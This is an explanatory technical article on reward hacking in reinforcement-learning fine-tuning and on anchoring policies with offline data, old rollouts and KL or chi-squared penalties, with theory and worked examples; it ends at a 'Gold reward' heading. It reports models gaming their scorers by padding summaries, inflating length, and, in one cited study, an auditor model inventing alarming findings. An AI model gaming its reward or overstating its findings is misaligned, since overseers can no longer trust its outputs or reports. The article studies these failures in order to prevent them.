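# Using offline and older samples to limit reward hacking in reinforcement learning

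## Reward models, their errors, and the samples a policy learns from

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning comes late in the training of language, image and video models, after the model has learned to imitate a large body of text or pictures. The model produces outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Scoring rules have flaws, and training tends to reinforce outputs that exploit them. The score then rises while the quality of the outputs stays the same or falls, which researchers call reward hacking. One family of remedies constrains the model with samples it did not just produce, such as a dataset written by people or the model's own outputs from earlier in training.

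Reward hacking persists in better models. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, cite evidence of it in the model cards (technical descriptions published with a release) of recent frontier systems. The form it takes depends on the scorer. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden faults. Under two simple scoring rules, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Image models find shortcuts that raise the score but make the picture look worse. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, consider visual reward models more prone to this problem than text reward models.

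### Where the reward comes from

The policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the environment only appends that token to the text. The reward is missing because a summary, unlike a game of Go, has no winner. Developers therefore have to learn the reward from human data.

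Usually they collect comparisons. Raters see two summaries of the same article and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, maps each prompt $x$ and output $y$ to a number $r(x,y)$, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability of winning:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

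Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 2 points higher than another has about an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

A reward model matches raters' preferences only on the kind of output they saw. Suppose raters compared summaries of 50 to 150 words, and the longer one usually won because it left out less. Length and completeness rise together in that data, so a reward model that responds to length fits the comparisons nearly as well as one that responds to completeness. The comparisons don't show how raters would judge a 600-word summary that makes every point four times, but the reward model still scores it, quite possibly highly.

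An exploit is an output that the reward model overrates. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the true reward is the quality that this score stands in for. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. Researchers often call this "overoptimization" when it develops gradually during training.

### How an exploit spreads

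In one update of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the trainer draws a batch of prompts. The policy generates a group of outputs (rollouts) for each prompt, and the reward model scores them. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The optimiser raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the reward, and derives the advantage from how far results exceed that prediction.

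As an example with invented numbers, suppose a summariser pads one summary in a hundred and the reward model gives longer summaries higher scores. With groups of eight, about one group in thirteen contains a padded summary. If the seven plain summaries score 1.0 each and the padded one scores 2.0, the padded summary gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the padded summary scored 1.1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. In a real group, the plain summaries' scores would also differ, which weakens the effect, but slightly overrating a padded summary can still strongly reinforce padding.

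The update makes padding more likely on this article and, since all prompts share the same weights, on other articles too. The next batch therefore contains more padded summaries, more of them outscore plain ones, and the next update makes padding more likely again. After the first chance sample, the policy doesn't need to discover anything new. If each update multiplies the odds of padding by 1.5, padded summaries go from 1% of the output to 10% after six updates, 57% after twelve and 94% after eighteen.

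Mathematical biologists use the term "replicator dynamics" for growth by a constant factor in the odds, and *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some policy-gradient methods take this form. Real training is less regular. In the GRPO example, the advantage of a padded summary shrinks to +1 once half the group is padded and to zero once the whole group is. After that, the reward model compares padded summaries with even longer ones, and the process can start again.

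Several groups have lately tried to put this growth on a formal footing. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to describe quantitatively which training pressures make a given trait of a model more or less common, a matter that people have so far mostly argued about in qualitative terms. The same question has a compact treatment in Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Let $s$ be 1 for a padded summary and 0 for a plain one, so that its average $T$ is the share of padded summaries. Let $\omega$ be the probability of an output after an update divided by its probability before. The new share is the old policy's average of $\omega s$, and since $\omega$ averages to 1,

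$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is the Price equation of evolutionary biology. A trait grows when the outputs that show it tend to be the ones whose probability the update raised. (A second term appears for internal traits, such as a pattern of activations, where the same output can score differently before and after the update. For visible properties like length it is zero.)

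If no output shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait cannot grow, however well it would score. Soubki and colleagues confirmed this in a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs for each. A language model gives every string some probability, so in practice the trait cannot grow if outputs showing it are too rare to turn up during training. The trait's starting frequency therefore matters a good deal. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* likewise combines selection with implicit priors over the patterns that selection acts on. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

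Under the equation, a trait can also spread without being rewarded itself. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which each question came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, and the scorer made no mistakes. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Padding could spread in the same way even under a reward model that ignored length, because complete summaries tend to be long.

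Computing $\omega$ requires the policy after the update, so the equation accounts only for growth that has already happened. It cannot be used to predict which exploit will become dominant.

Reward hacking through length also occurs in real training runs. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran plain PPO on a model with two billion parameters. Average response length on a standard benchmark rose from 899 to 2,008, and a judge model preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's only 0.37% of the time. With a reward model built to separate quality from length, responses grew to 3,672 and won no comparisons. Some of this is probably training instability rather than hacking. Fu and colleagues found that very large rewards destabilise the critic, and their remedy, which bounds the reward, helped less under GRPO, which has no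 critic. A method that improves such a run may therefore have stopped an exploit, or it may have kept training stable.

### Fresh, old and fixed samples

The padding example used only on-policy samples, which are samples generated by the current policy. All other samples are off-policy. Offline samples come from a dataset fixed before training, whether people or a model wrote them. Stale samples are rollouts from an earlier version of the policy, and their staleness is the number of policy updates made since that version.

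Developers mostly use stale samples to save money. Generation is slow, and an image model may need dozens or hundreds of steps for a single picture, so using each rollout for more than one update saves time. Much of the research on staleness therefore measures speed, stability or accuracy rather than reward hacking.

Old samples misrepresent the current policy, and importance weights correct for that. The importance weight of a sample is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Suppose the stored rollouts date from a time when 2% of summaries were padded, and the current figure is 20%. Each stored padded summary then has a weight of about 10. (The formula for this ratio in Liu and colleagues has the reference model, explained below, in the denominator. For the correction to work, the policy that generated the sample has to stand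 there.)

PPO and GRPO clip large importance weights, commonly at 1.2 for samples with a positive advantage. Past that point, the sample adds nothing to the policy gradient. With fresh rollouts, clipping limits only the size of each step, because the next batch comes from the updated policy and the limit is then measured from that policy. Twenty updates that each raised a probability by a factor of 1.2 would multiply it by about 38.

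### Two directions of drift

Restraining a policy requires measuring how far it has moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own samples and is large when the policy often produces outputs that the reference model would almost never produce. Forward KL averages over samples from the reference model or a dataset and is large when the policy has stopped producing outputs like those samples.

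The direction of the KL divergence can matter a lot for reward hacking. Suppose the reference model produces a summary that repeats one sentence forty times once in a million attempts, and the trained policy produces it one time in ten. Reverse KL is then about 1.06 nats. Forward KL is about 0.11 nats, nearly all of it from the ten percent of probability that ordinary summaries lost. If the reference model produced the exploit only once in a billion attempts, reverse KL would rise to 1.75 nats and forward KL would barely change, because it depends on how much probability ordinary outputs lost and hardly at all on where that probability went.

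### Samples as an anchor

Developers can respond to an exploit by repairing the scorer. Rosu and Wang, for example, replaced their scoring rules with comparisons between pairs of investigations, which proved more robust. Anchoring instead leaves the reward model unchanged and keeps the policy close to an anchor. When the anchor is a set of samples, developers can use it in three main ways, which interfere with the spread of an exploit at different points.

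Training only on a fixed dataset removes the sampling step. The policy may imitate the data, learn directly from recorded preferences, or weight the recorded outputs by their reward. In each case, a 600-word summary that isn't in the dataset never receives a score, so it never gets a positive advantage. This protection is incomplete because the dataset may contain exploits of its own, such as its longest summaries, and because lowering the probability of some recorded outputs can raise the probability of unrecorded ones. Sun and van der Schaar also point out that a policy that cannot try anything outside the data may be unable to improve much on what the data shows.

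When a data loss is added to online training, the policy still generates rollouts and learns from their rewards, but each update also raises the probability of some examples from a dataset. Up to a constant, this loss is the forward KL from the data to the policy, so it has the limitation described above. It pulls the policy towards ordinary summaries but does not specifically penalize the padded one. Whether the pull is strong enough to prevent the exploit depends on the loss's weight relative to the reward and on whether the dataset covers the prompts where the exploit appears.

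Reusing older rollouts delays the feedback. An exploit that the policy began producing yesterday is missing from a store of rollouts collected last week, so training on that store cannot reinforce it. If an exploit is already in the store, its effect depends on how the trainer handles importance weights. Full weights aim for the same average update as fresh samples, which removes the anchoring effect except for extra noise and the effect of any behavior missing from the store. With clipping, a stored padded summary stops contributing to the update once padding is 1.2 times as likely as it was when the store was filled, and this limit stays fixed until someone refreshes the store. With no correction, an exploit in the store keeps its high score and is reinforced every time the trainer replays it. Unlike human-written text, old rollouts are only as good as the policy that produced them and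 the reward model that scored them.

### Old weights as an anchor

The most common anchor in practice is a frozen reference model rather than a set of samples. In the usual KL penalty, the trainer subtracts from the reward a multiple of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the current policy's probability for a token and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's. Averaged over the policy's rollouts, this log-ratio is the reverse KL. The reference model can assign a probability to any output, including an exploit that no dataset contains, whereas samples provide information only about the outputs they include and, through the policy's generalisation, similar ones. However, the reference model reproduces the tendencies of the starting checkpoint, while a dataset can contain better summaries than that checkpoint would write.

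In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, raising the weight of this penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, so old weights can help. Checkpoint resets also use old weights. The trainer moves the policy's weights all or part of the way back to an earlier state. A reset reverses the rise in an exploit's probability, but it does not change the reward model, so the policy may well find the same exploit again.

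Many studies combine these methods. A run that trains on old rollouts often uses a KL penalty too, so an improvement can be attributed to the rollouts only if the comparison run used the same penalty.

A harder problem is that a method can appear to reduce hacking when it only slows learning. If a method made the summariser learn half as fast and changed nothing else, the summariser would show 10% padding at the twelfth update, compared with 57% in the unmodified run. A comparison at that point would suggest a large reduction in hacking, but the slower run would also reach 57% at the twenty-fourth update. Clipping, stale data and an extra loss can all slow a policy in this way, and they slow real improvements as well as exploits. Each kind of anchor should therefore be judged by whether the policy ends up with more true reward for the same proxy reward, rather than just taking longer to produce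 the same padded summaries.

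## What theory says about holding a policy to data

A slower run and a safer run can look alike at the twelfth update even though they would end with different policies. For the usual combinations of reward and penalty, theory gives a formula for the best possible policy, and this formula shows how much probability an exploit would get if training ran to completion.

### The optimum under a reverse-KL penalty

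Take one prompt $x$ and a penalty weight $\beta$. Training with a reverse-KL penalty maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Now define a second policy by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting it into the objective gives $J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the optimum.

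An output that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. Any other output can become much more likely, because the multiplier is exponential in the reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that with rewards between 0 and $R$, the probability of an output can grow by a factor of about $e^{R/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.05$, a common setting, and $R=1$, this factor is roughly 485 million. In the earlier example, the reference model wrote a summary repeating one sentence forty times only once in a million attempts. If the reward model scored that summary 1 and every ordinary summary 0, it would make up 99.8% of the optimal policy's output. A much larger $\beta$ would prevent this but would also hold back real improvements.

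### Coverage and pessimism

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. Suppose training picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest proxy reward from some set, and compare it with any other policy $\pi^\circ$ in that set. Since $\hat J(\hat\pi)\ge\hat J(\pi^\circ)$,

$$J(\pi^\circ)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[J(\pi^\circ)-\hat J(\pi^\circ)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

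The left bracket is the amount by which the reward model underrates the comparison policy. The right bracket is the amount by which it overrates the trained policy, and reward hacking makes this bracket large. Both are averages over outputs that the two policies produce. If every policy in the set produces only outputs where the reward model errs by at most 0.1, the trained policy can be at most 0.2 worse than the best policy in the set, however wrong the reward model is elsewhere.

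Coverage measures how far a reward model's accuracy near its own data carries over to another policy. Huang and colleagues use the coefficient

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

It equals 1 for the reference model, and $1/p$ for a policy that always gives a single output of reference probability $p$. If $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's outputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds its average error on the outputs of $\pi$ by $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C^\pi=4$, the bound is 0.2. For a policy that always repeats one sentence forty times, $C^\pi$ is a million and the bound is 100, which is no information at all about a reward that runs from 0 to 1. (Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so the full proof works with differences. The argument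 is the same.)

Pessimism means ranking policies by the worst value that is plausible given the data. In practice, the trainer subtracts a penalty as large as the reward model's possible error. This removes the advantage of overrated outputs far from the data, leaving only the error on the comparison policy. Theorists call the resulting guarantee single-policy concentrability, which means that the amount of data needed depends on how well the data cover one good policy. Without pessimism, the data may have to cover every policy that training could select. That is infeasible for a summariser, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different texts of 100 tokens, and the reference model must give some of them a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less.

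Staying near the data can even compensate for a bad reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) documents offline training that succeeds with incorrect rewards. It attributes this to an algorithm that avoids leaving the data (the "survival instinct" of the title) combined with a dataset whose bias happens to favour good behaviour. The argument doesn't apply without such a dataset. The paper advises training an offline method on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the data. That control would be worth running in studies of reward hacking, where experimenters could otherwise credit the anchor for good behaviour that came from a well-written dataset.

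### A penalty that grows with poor coverage

The KL penalty makes a poor pessimist, because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ while the possible reward error grows much faster. Huang and colleagues replace it with the chi-squared divergence, which up to constants is $C^\pi$ itself. The trained policy's reward may be too high by $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}$, but the penalty takes away $\beta C^{\hat\pi}$, and the difference can never exceed $\varepsilon^2/4\beta$ however far the policy strays. Adding the comparison policy's share, and ignoring constants,

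$$J(\pi^\circ)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^\circ}}+\beta\,C^{\pi^\circ}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

The middle term is the loss from too strong a penalty, and the last term is the loss from too weak a one. With $\beta$ near $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi^\circ}}$, all three terms are similar in size. Nobody knows $C^{\pi^\circ}$ in advance, but choosing $\beta$ without it still gives a guarantee, with $C^{\pi^\circ}$ in place of its square root.

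The χPO algorithm modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular way to train on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO solves the formula for $\pi_\beta$ for the reward. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must be $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when the rewards of two responses are subtracted, so the Bradley–Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy. χPO replaces $\log z$ in this loss with $z+\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, and it limits the growth in any output's probability to a factor of about $1+R/\beta$. In the example of the repeated sentence, the exploit's probability would rise from 1 in a million to about 18 in a million, instead of the exploit dominating the policy's outputs.

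Huang and colleagues also construct a small problem in which the two penalties give very different results. The reference model gives a decent answer (true reward 0.5) half the time and a worthless one most of the rest. Two other answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. There is a fair chance that neither appears in the data, in which case the learner can't tell them apart and may well pick the reward function that swaps them. With the swapped rewards, $n=1000$ and $\beta=1/\sqrt n\approx0.03$, the KL optimum gives the worthless rare answer 99.99% of the probability, while the optimum with the added chi-squared penalty gives it 0.8%. Raising $\beta$ stops the KL version from favoring this answer but leaves more probability on the common worthless one. Even with the best $\beta$ at each $n$, the KL version's shortfall against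 the decent answer shrinks exponentially more slowly than χPO's.

The theorem behind χPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the compared responses come from the reference model, that the trainable policies include the regularised optimum, and that the implied reward differences stay within a known bound. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, preferences may not fit any single score, as when raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a single-policy guarantee for such preferences, even when it only has to choose between two candidate preference models.

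### A supervised loss as an adversary

Adding an imitation loss to preference training is an old habit. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive it from pessimism. They start from a contest between the policy and a reward model that an adversary chooses:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+L(r)\Big\}$$

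Here $L(r)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons, $\eta$ sets the adversary's strength, and "base" is a distribution that the data cover, such as the preferred responses. The adversary chooses a reward model that fits the comparisons but gives the policy a low score relative to the baseline. If no rater ever compared a 600-word summary with anything, the adversary can lower that summary's score without worsening the fit. Lowering the score of a summary like those in the data would worsen the fit or also lower the baseline's score.

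The next step swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum. With the reward fixed, the best policy is the familiar $\pi_\beta$, and its regularised value is $\beta\log Z$. Writing the reward in terms of its optimal policy, as DPO does, cancels $\log Z$ and leaves

$$\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{base}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]+L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)$$

The left term is the supervised loss on baseline responses. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), and they illustrate it with three responses and one comparison, in which $a$ beats $b$. The DPO loss is lowest when $b$ has probability zero, but it doesn't determine how the remaining probability is divided between $a$ and an unseen response $c$. A policy can therefore give $c$ half its probability and still minimize the loss, even if $c$ is the worst of the three. The supervised term prevents this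 by pushing the probability of $a$ to 1.

RPO's shortfall in true reward against any comparison policy that the data cover shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of preference comparisons. The theorem requires Bradley–Terry preferences, a class of bounded reward models that contains the true one, and an exact solution of the contest. Swapping the maximum and minimum also requires the class of reward models to be compact and to behave like a convex set. The second condition means, roughly, that for any two reward models in the class, the class also contains one that does at least as well for the adversary as their average.

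Huang and colleagues object that language models do not satisfy this condition. They show that without it, DPO with a supervised loss loses the single-policy guarantee and fails on their problem with the two rare answers. The two candidate reward functions in that problem are mirror images. They fit the data equally well and have the same supervised loss on the reference model's samples, so the loss cannot be used to choose between them. A convex class would also contain their average, which gives both rare answers a reward of 0.5. The average fits the data just as well and has a lower supervised loss, so the method would choose it and the rare answers would stay rare.

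The objection seems right, so the general guarantee doesn't hold for language models. But it doesn't show that a supervised loss is useless on them. The three-response example is still valid, and experiments are needed to find out whether real models behave more like that example or like the mirror images.

### What fresh samples add

Training on a fixed dataset does not necessarily confine the policy to it, as the response $c$ shows. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this in a theorem about coverage, assuming Bradley–Terry preferences and a bounded true reward. To reach the optimal policy, DPO and similar offline methods need data with global coverage, meaning that no policy gives any output more than a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference model. Online training against a learned reward model needs this bound only for policies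 within a given reverse-KL distance of the reference model.

Such online training still uses a reward model fitted to the old comparisons, with no new judgements. Its advantage is that drift from the reference policy can be measured in the policy's own rollouts. DPO is derived from an objective with a reverse-KL penalty, but Song and colleagues prove that the policy it finds can have infinite reverse KL when coverage is partial. In the three-response example, the reference probability of $c$ is 0.1, so an online policy that produces $c$ half the time loses $\beta\log 5$, or about $1.6\beta$, of reward on each such rollout. Song and colleagues therefore propose HyPO, a hybrid that applies the DPO loss to the dataset and estimates the reverse-KL penalty from fresh samples.

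Fresh samples also contribute to the feedback loop that caused padding to spread. When a sample contains an exploit, the reward model reinforces it while the penalty discourages it. HyPO uses fresh samples only to compute the penalty.

The weaker coverage condition is also more demanding than it sounds. Song and colleagues note that a small reverse KL allows an enormous change in the probability of one output. A policy with a reverse KL of 0.1 nats from the reference model can produce an output 1% of the time even if the reference model produces it about 22,000 times less often. Online training therefore has a useful guarantee only if such outputs don't exist or the reward model happens to score them accurately.

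The three groups also interpret differently the fall in probability that DPO often causes for both preferred and rejected responses during training. Liu and colleagues treat the fall for preferred responses as a sign of overoptimization. Song and colleagues argue that it can be desirable, because when a dataset holds only mediocre responses, a policy that generalises well should shift probability to better ones outside the data. In Huang and colleagues' problem, the same fall accompanies a shift to a worthless answer. The fall therefore shows that the policy has moved away from the data, but not whether the responses it now favours are better.

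### Rare outputs with extreme errors

All the guarantees so far assume bounded rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what a KL penalty achieves when the error in the reward can be arbitrarily large. If the error is light-tailed (large errors are at least exponentially rare), weakening the penalty leads to optimal policies with arbitrarily high true utility. If it is heavy-tailed (large errors are more common than that), some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more utility than the base model.

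When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise it greatly while staying close to the reference model. Suppose a policy copies the reference model except in a fraction $\delta$ of cases, where it draws from the outputs that score above $t$. If those outputs have total probability $q$ under the reference model, the reverse KL is at most $\delta\log(1/q)$ and the average proxy reward rises by about $\delta t$. Take the heavy tail $q=t^{-3}$, with $t$ a million and $\delta$ one in a thousand. The average proxy reward then rises by about 1,000, while the reverse KL is at most 0.041 nats. The other 99.9% of outputs are unchanged, so the true quality hardly changes. With $q=e^{-t}$ instead, a gain of $\delta t$ adds about $\delta t$ nats of reverse KL, so the KL penalty exceeds the gain for any $\beta$ above 1. In the formula for the optimum, a heavy-tailed reward makes $Z(x)$ infinite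 at every $\beta$, so no optimal policy exists.

Kwa and colleagues adapted a discrete optimisation method to search for the extremes of reward models and found them consistent with light tails, but warn that future sources of reward may differ. Bounding the reward, as Fu and colleagues did to stabilise PPO, rules out the extreme case. It doesn't rule out ordinary reward hacking, since the repeated sentence took over with a reward of just 1.

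### Forward KL and the DDRL theorem

The reverse-KL penalty's reliance on the reference model is a weakness for image and video models. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many steps, and the penalty compares the two models' predictions at the intermediate states that the policy visits. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy seeking reward drifts into states where the reference model had little training, so its predictions there are unreliable. In one of the paper's runs, the measured KL stabilized while noise textures spread through the videos.

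Their method, Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning (DDRL), measures the penalty on data samples instead, which makes it a forward KL. For a data distribution $p$, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\lambda\!\left(\frac{r(y)-b}{\beta}\right)\right]-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi),\qquad \lambda(u)=-e^{-u},\qquad b=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

The offset $b$ is a kind of average reward. The forward KL equals $-\mathbb{E}_p[\log\pi]$ up to a constant. For a diffusion model, this is the standard training loss with suitable weights on the steps. Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that the optimal policy is proportional to $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which is also the optimal policy under a reverse-KL penalty with the data as reference.

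The theorem holds. Write $\lambda(y)$ for the transformed reward of output $y$. Maximising over all distributions, with a multiplier $\mu$ for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, gives

$$\lambda(y)+\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}=\mu\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\pi(y)=\frac{p(y)}{\mu-\lambda(y)}$$

Setting $\mu=0$ yields $\pi(y)=p(y)\,e^{(r(y)-b)/\beta}$, and the choice of $b$ makes this sum to one. The published proof stops there, but outputs missing from the data need a separate check because the equation above doesn't apply to them. Giving such an output a little probability changes the objective at the rate $\lambda(y)-\mu=\lambda(y)$. The transform is negative everywhere, so this always lowers the objective, and the output gets no probability. The result also requires the average in $b$ to be taken over the same distribution as the penalty, whereas the paper defines it with the reference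 model and then allows a dataset in the reference model's place.

The algorithm that Ye and colleagues actually run omits the transform, to keep reward scales comparable with other methods. Their paper acknowledges that simply exchanging reverse for forward KL gives a different optimum. With the reward left as it is, $\lambda(y)=r(y)/\beta$ and

$$\pi(y)=\frac{p(y)}{\mu-r(y)/\beta}$$

Now $\mu$ must be at least as large as $r/\beta$ for every possible output, including those that no dataset contains. If the probabilities sum to less than one even at the smallest permitted $\mu$, the remainder goes to the missing output with the highest reward.

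### Three answers

This example, which is not from any of these papers, shows the size of the effect. Two ordinary answers, A and B, each have probability 0.5 in the data, and their proxy rewards are 0 and 1 respectively. The exploit, C, is absent from the data and has a proxy reward of 4. The reward scale stays fixed, and the data distribution is also the reference model.

| Penalty | $\beta$ | C in the data | A | B | C |
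|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 0% |
| Forward KL, with transform | 1 | 0% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 0% |
| Forward KL, no transform | 1 | 0% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 70.8% |
| Forward KL, no transform | 4 | 0% | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1% | 20.7% | 56.4% | 22.9% |
| Forward KL, no transform | 1 | 1% | 12.3% | 16.4% | 71.2% |

Without the transform and at $\beta=1$, the smallest permitted $\mu$ is 4, which gives A a probability of $0.5/4$, B a probability of $0.5/3$, and C the rest. Moving this far from the data raises the average reward to 3.0 but adds a forward KL of 1.24 nats, for a net value of 1.76. The best policy that avoids C has a net value of 0.61. Once $\beta$ exceeds 24/7 (about 3.4), leaving the data no longer raises the net value, and C gets zero probability.

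In the last two rows, A and B each have data probability 0.495 and C has 0.01. The reverse-KL optimum now gives C 23%. It excluded C before only because C had zero probability, and a language model gives almost no output zero probability. The forward-KL result barely changes, since this penalty does not depend on where the displaced probability goes.

The transform keeps C's probability at zero by flattening high rewards. At $\beta=1$ it turns the rewards of A, B and C into −1.86, −0.68 and −0.03, so C's lead over B shrinks from 3 to 0.65. But the objective falls by only 0.03 for each unit of probability on C, and an offset $b$ that is 0.1 too high would raise C's probability to about 6%. A trainer that estimated the offset from small groups of rollouts could easily make an error of that size.

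These figures can't be used to predict where DDRL will end up, because DDRL divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of rollouts, and that changes as the policy moves. At the policy in the table's top row, the standard deviation is 0.44, so C's lead over B is 6.8 units after the division. At the policy that produces C 70.8% of the time, the standard deviation is 1.58 and the same lead is only 1.9 units. DDRL therefore doesn't maximise the fixed-scale objective. For very large groups, we can still calculate where its updates cancel out, which is where the policy produces C 49% of the time for $\beta=1$ and 4% for $\beta=4$. Compared with a fixed scale, normalisation reduces C's share when $\beta=1$, but when $\beta=4$ it lets the policy learn an exploit that the fixed scale would have prevented.

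### From exact objectives to finite samples

The formula for $\pi_\beta$ and the DDRL theorem assume exact averages, a policy that can represent any distribution, and an optimiser that reaches the maximum. The failure that Kwa and colleagues describe relies on the same assumptions. Useless policies with high reward exist, but training would still have to find them. In practice, DDRL's diffusion loss has the advantage that a trainer can estimate it without bias by drawing examples from the dataset. But a finite dataset is not the distribution it came from. If the theorem were applied literally to a dataset of 8,000 videos, the optimal policy would produce only those videos. Anything new comes from the way the network generalises, which the theorem doesn't cover.

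The guarantees for χPO and RPO hold with high probability for a finite number of comparisons, so they cover the case where the learner has to infer the reward from limited data. They assume perfect optimisation and a network that can represent the required policy. Their constants also grow exponentially with the range of the reward, $R$. For $R=5$, the factor $e^{2R}$ in the χPO bound is about 22,000. The bounds therefore describe how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but a developer can't use them to work out how many comparisons to collect.

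The reverse-KL penalty on rollouts lies in between. For a language model, both probabilities in the log-ratio can be computed exactly, so averaging the log-ratio over fresh rollouts gives an unbiased estimate of the penalty. For a diffusion model, the estimate still depends on the reference model's predictions in unfamiliar states.

None of these results covers a store of old rollouts that the trainer refreshes from time to time, but the formula for the optimum implies that refreshing can weaken the penalty. Suppose the policy reaches its optimum against one anchor and then becomes the next anchor. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $k$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}$, as if the penalty weight had been $\beta/k$ from the start. With C at 1% in the original reference model and $\beta=4$, the first round raises it only to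 2.3%. After four rounds it reaches 22.9%, the same as with a fixed anchor and $\beta=1$, and further rounds move it towards 100%.

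## How experiments tell that a policy exploits its reward model

Finding out whether a real network ever gets near the bad optimum takes experiments, and measuring the proxy reward is not enough. The proxy reward rises both when summaries improve and when they are merely padded, and an anchor can lower it by preventing padding or just by slowing learning. Experimenters therefore need a second measure that training does not optimise, and a fair point at which to compare runs.

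### Gold reward

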